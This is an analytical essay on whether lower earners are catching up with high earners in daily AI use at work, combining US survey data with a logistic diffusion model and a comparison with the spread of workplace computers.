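Daily use doubled between the first and last rows, while the share using AI at all rose by only a third, so much of the growth in daily use must have come from people who already used AI occasionally. That favours high earners, because more of them had already tried it.

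Polls of all adults, which include personal use, are harder to compare over time. Half of US adults used an AI service in one week of March 2026, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). The detailed results, in Ipsos' *Epoch AI* (2026), show that 34 per cent of these users did so on one day, 49 per cent on two to five days and 16 per cent on six or seven. About 8 per cent of adults therefore used AI nearly every day. This is a strict measure of habitual use at work, since it excludes people who use AI every weekday but not at weekends. The answer options also changed in October, when Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly series with a top category of "5 or more days". That category will include more people than the old one even if habits have not changed.

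These totals don't show who is taking up AI. Gallup's breakdowns by type of job give a better indication, and they show little catching up. In mid-2025, 27 per cent of white-collar employees used AI at least a few times a week, up 12 percentage points in a year. The share among production and front-line workers was 9 per cent, down slightly from 11 per cent in 2023.

AI use has risen among a broader group, employees whose jobs can't be done remotely. Gallup found that 17 per cent of them used AI frequently in the last quarter of 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2023. This group includes nurses, teachers and shop managers as well as factory workers, which probably explains why its use rose while that of front-line workers did not. But frequent use among all employees more than doubled over much the same period, so even this group was not catching up. In the last quarter of 2025, 7 per cent of the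 group used AI daily, compared with 19 per cent of employees whose jobs can be done remotely.

By August 2026, 44 per cent of employees in technology, 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services used AI every day. In the other seven industries the figure ranged from 8 to 17 per cent.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes another series, from a quarterly online survey. Weekly use of generative AI for work rose from 28 per cent of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 39 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026). In the same survey, the share of construction and extraction workers who used it for their job averaged about a third in both the year from mid-2024 and the following year (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

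The construction figures are noisy. They fell from 43 to 27 per cent in one quarter, which suggests that few construction workers answered. Without the initial 43 per cent reading, use would have risen by about three percentage points between the two years, still much less than among workers in general.

### Is there a trend by pay?

The best test of whether lower earners are catching up would be a survey that reported AI use by pay at several dates. The closest to this are two small NORC polls, which asked US adults in April and August 2025 how often they used AI at their workplace. The share using it at all rose by 6 percentage points among people with incomes under $30,000, by 8 points between $30,000 and $60,000, and by 5 points between $60,000 and $100,000, but fell by 2 points above $100,000. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 33 points to 25.

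This is weak evidence that lower earners are catching up rapidly. Each poll had fewer than 1,300 respondents. If they were spread evenly over the four income groups, each of those changes would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could account for any of them. The breakdown also doesn't match NORC's overall figures, which imply that use at work rose by 9 points, more than in any of the four groups. And NORC found that 22 per cent used AI at work daily in August 2025, more than twice Gallup's figure for the same month.

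NORC's figures for personal use are more coherent. Personal use rose by 15 points among the poorest group and 6 points among the richest, narrowing the gap between them from 30 points to 21. The poorest may be catching up faster at home than at work, which would make sense because anyone with a phone can try a chatbot, whereas the uses at work depend on the job.

### How many years behind are lower earners?

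Without a proper trend by pay, a rough calculation can turn the FT's gap into a delay. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest when about half of people have them, and slowly again as the last few join. The simplest version is the logistic curve. If *p* is the share of a group using AI daily, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *r* × (*t* − *m*)

where *t* is the date, *m* is the date at which half the group uses AI daily, and *r* is the pace. On this curve the odds of use grow by the same percentage every year. Suppose that high and lower earners follow the same curve at the same pace, with lower earners starting later. The delay then follows in three steps:

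1. Gallup's daily rate rose from 4 per cent in mid-2023 to 16 per cent in August 2026. The odds rose from 0.042 to 0.190, or 4.6 times. The natural logarithm of 4.6 is 1.52, and dividing it by 3.2 years gives a pace of 0.475 a year.
2. The FT's rates of 60 and 16 per cent give an odds ratio of 7.9, whose natural logarithm is 2.07.
3. Dividing 2.07 by 0.475 gives 4.4 years.

Lower earners would therefore be nearly four and a half years behind, and 60 per cent of them would use AI daily by the summer of 2030.

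The answer depends heavily on the pace of growth. Daily use did not grow between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so measuring from mid-2024 instead gives a pace of 0.69 and a delay of only three years. The St. Louis Fed's series for weekly use at work gives a pace of 0.28 and a delay of more than seven years. That series may be the better guide if the FT's headline describes use on a given workday rather than daily use.

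When lower earners reach the high earners' old rate, they will still be behind, because the high earners' rate will have risen too. The table shows both groups' progress along the curve from March 2026.

| Stage | High earners (%) | Lower earners (%) | Gap (points) | Years at 0.69 | Years at 0.475 | Years at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT survey | 60 | 16 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Widest gap | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
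| Lower earners reach 60% | 92 | 60 | 32 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Gap falls to 10 points | 98 | 88 | 10 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 13 |

The gap would first widen a little, so a larger gap in the tracker's next few waves would not prove Frey wrong. The odds ratio is a better guide. It stays at 7.9 throughout this table, so a fall would mean lower earners were taking up AI faster than high earners had at the same stage. In the last row, the gap has almost closed. That would take five to eight years at either of Gallup's paces, which is within Frey's decade, but 13 years at the slowest pace.

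### Why the calculation may fail

The calculation assumes that nearly everyone will end up using AI daily. That is doubtful for cleaners, drivers and care workers, whose jobs may offer little reason to use it. If only half of lower-paid jobs ever involve daily use, lower earners will never reach the 60 per cent rate that high earners had in early 2026.

A ceiling of this kind shortens the estimated delay but makes the gap permanent. With a limit of 50 per cent, lower earners' 16 per cent is already about a third of the way to the top. If everyone in the high-earning group eventually used AI daily, the same method would put lower earners only 2.4 years behind on their own curve, but the final gap would be 50 points. If high earners levelled off at 90 per cent, the final gap would be 40 points, close to where it is today.

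The method can fail badly, as it would have for computer use at work. In 1984 the odds ratio between graduates and high school leavers was 3.1. Over the next nine years, computer use across the workforce rose from 25 to 47 per cent, a pace of about 0.11 in log odds a year. At that pace, high school leavers would have reached the graduates' 1984 rate of 42 per cent in about ten and a half years, in 1995. But only 36 per cent of them used a computer at work in 1997, and only 40 per cent in 2003, because many of their jobs did not need one.

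Nobody knows how far AI use at work can spread. Besides the privacy rules that hold back clerical workers, Bick and colleagues point to the consequences of errors in tasks such as prescribing treatment. Better tools or new rules could change these limits. AI can also create work that suits it. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that AI had created new tasks for 21 per cent of employed people who used it for work.

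### What could speed up or slow down the process?

Cost is the strongest reason to expect lower earners to catch up faster than they did with computers. An employer had to buy a computer for each worker, whereas most workers already own a phone that can run a free chatbot. On the logistic measure, daily AI use has spread more than four times as fast as computers did. Phone makers and software companies are also adding AI to ordinary products, so a shop assistant may begin using it to summarise messages or translate a customer's question without deciding to adopt it.

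Personal use may be growing even faster. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that the share of US adults using AI weekly rose from 52 per cent in February to 65 per cent in May. Gallup's figure for any use at work rose by only about 2 points over roughly the same period. People who learn to use a chatbot at home can bring the skill to work if their job includes tasks they can use it for.

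Employers are rolling out AI too. The share of US employees who told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41 per cent in February 2026 to 49 per cent in August. This could help lower-paid office staff most, because they have less freedom to choose their own tools. Clerical workers probably came to use computers as much as their managers did because employers introduced them. But a company can integrate AI at head office and not in its warehouses. Only 32 per cent of employees used AI at least a few times a week in August. In May, only 36 per cent of those at organisations with AI strongly agreed that their manager supported the team's use of it.

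The main obstacle to lower earners catching up is the kind of work they do. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) analysed a survey of about 80,000 workers in eight countries and found that between 16 and 40 per cent neither used AI nor felt they needed training in it. These workers were more likely to be older, in manual occupations and less engaged with their work. Some may be wrong about what AI could do for them, but a bricklayer who sees no use for a chatbot at work may be right.

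Better tools could also help high earners stay ahead, because the most capable ones often cost money and agents work best for people who understand the task. Lower earners could catch up if agents become cheap and easy enough to direct. Otherwise, they may reach daily use of chatbots just as high earners start handing whole projects to agents.

### Equal access and equal depth of use

Daily users include both someone who has a phone translate a safety notice every morning and a solicitor who spends four hours a day drafting contracts with AI. Even if everyone had access to the same tools and the gap in daily use closed, AI might still increase the solicitor's output far more.

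Graduates were much more likely than high school leavers to use a computer at work, and those who did used it for more kinds of task. In 2003, 57 per cent of graduates who used a computer at work used it for at least four kinds of task, such as spreadsheets, email and word processing, compared with 29 per cent of high school leavers who used one. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group who used a computer at all gives about 47 per cent of all working graduates and 12 per cent of all working high school leavers. That ratio of four to one is twice the ratio for any computer use. NCES gives almost the same percentages among computer users for 2001, so the difference in how widely the two groups used their computers had not begun to shrink.

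Depth of use seems to matter for AI too. Kemp's report on the second quarter of 2026 found that 45 per cent of employees who used AI for one or two purposes said it had improved their productivity, compared with 90 per cent of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp cautions that people may find more uses for AI because they benefit more from it, and that some jobs offer more opportunities to use it. Gallup also found that 21 per cent of leaders said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13 per cent of employees who don't manage anyone.

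Across the workforce, the number of people using AI is growing faster than the share of working time each user spends using it. The share of all working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If weekly users worked average hours, they used AI for about 14.5 per cent of their working time at the start and 16 per cent at the end, so roughly three-quarters of the growth came from new users. The typical new user therefore does not yet rely on AI for much of the day.

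No published series breaks down hours of AI use by pay. Later waves of the FT-Focaldata tracker could show whether lower earners who start using AI come to use it for more of their work or still only ask a free chatbot an occasional question.
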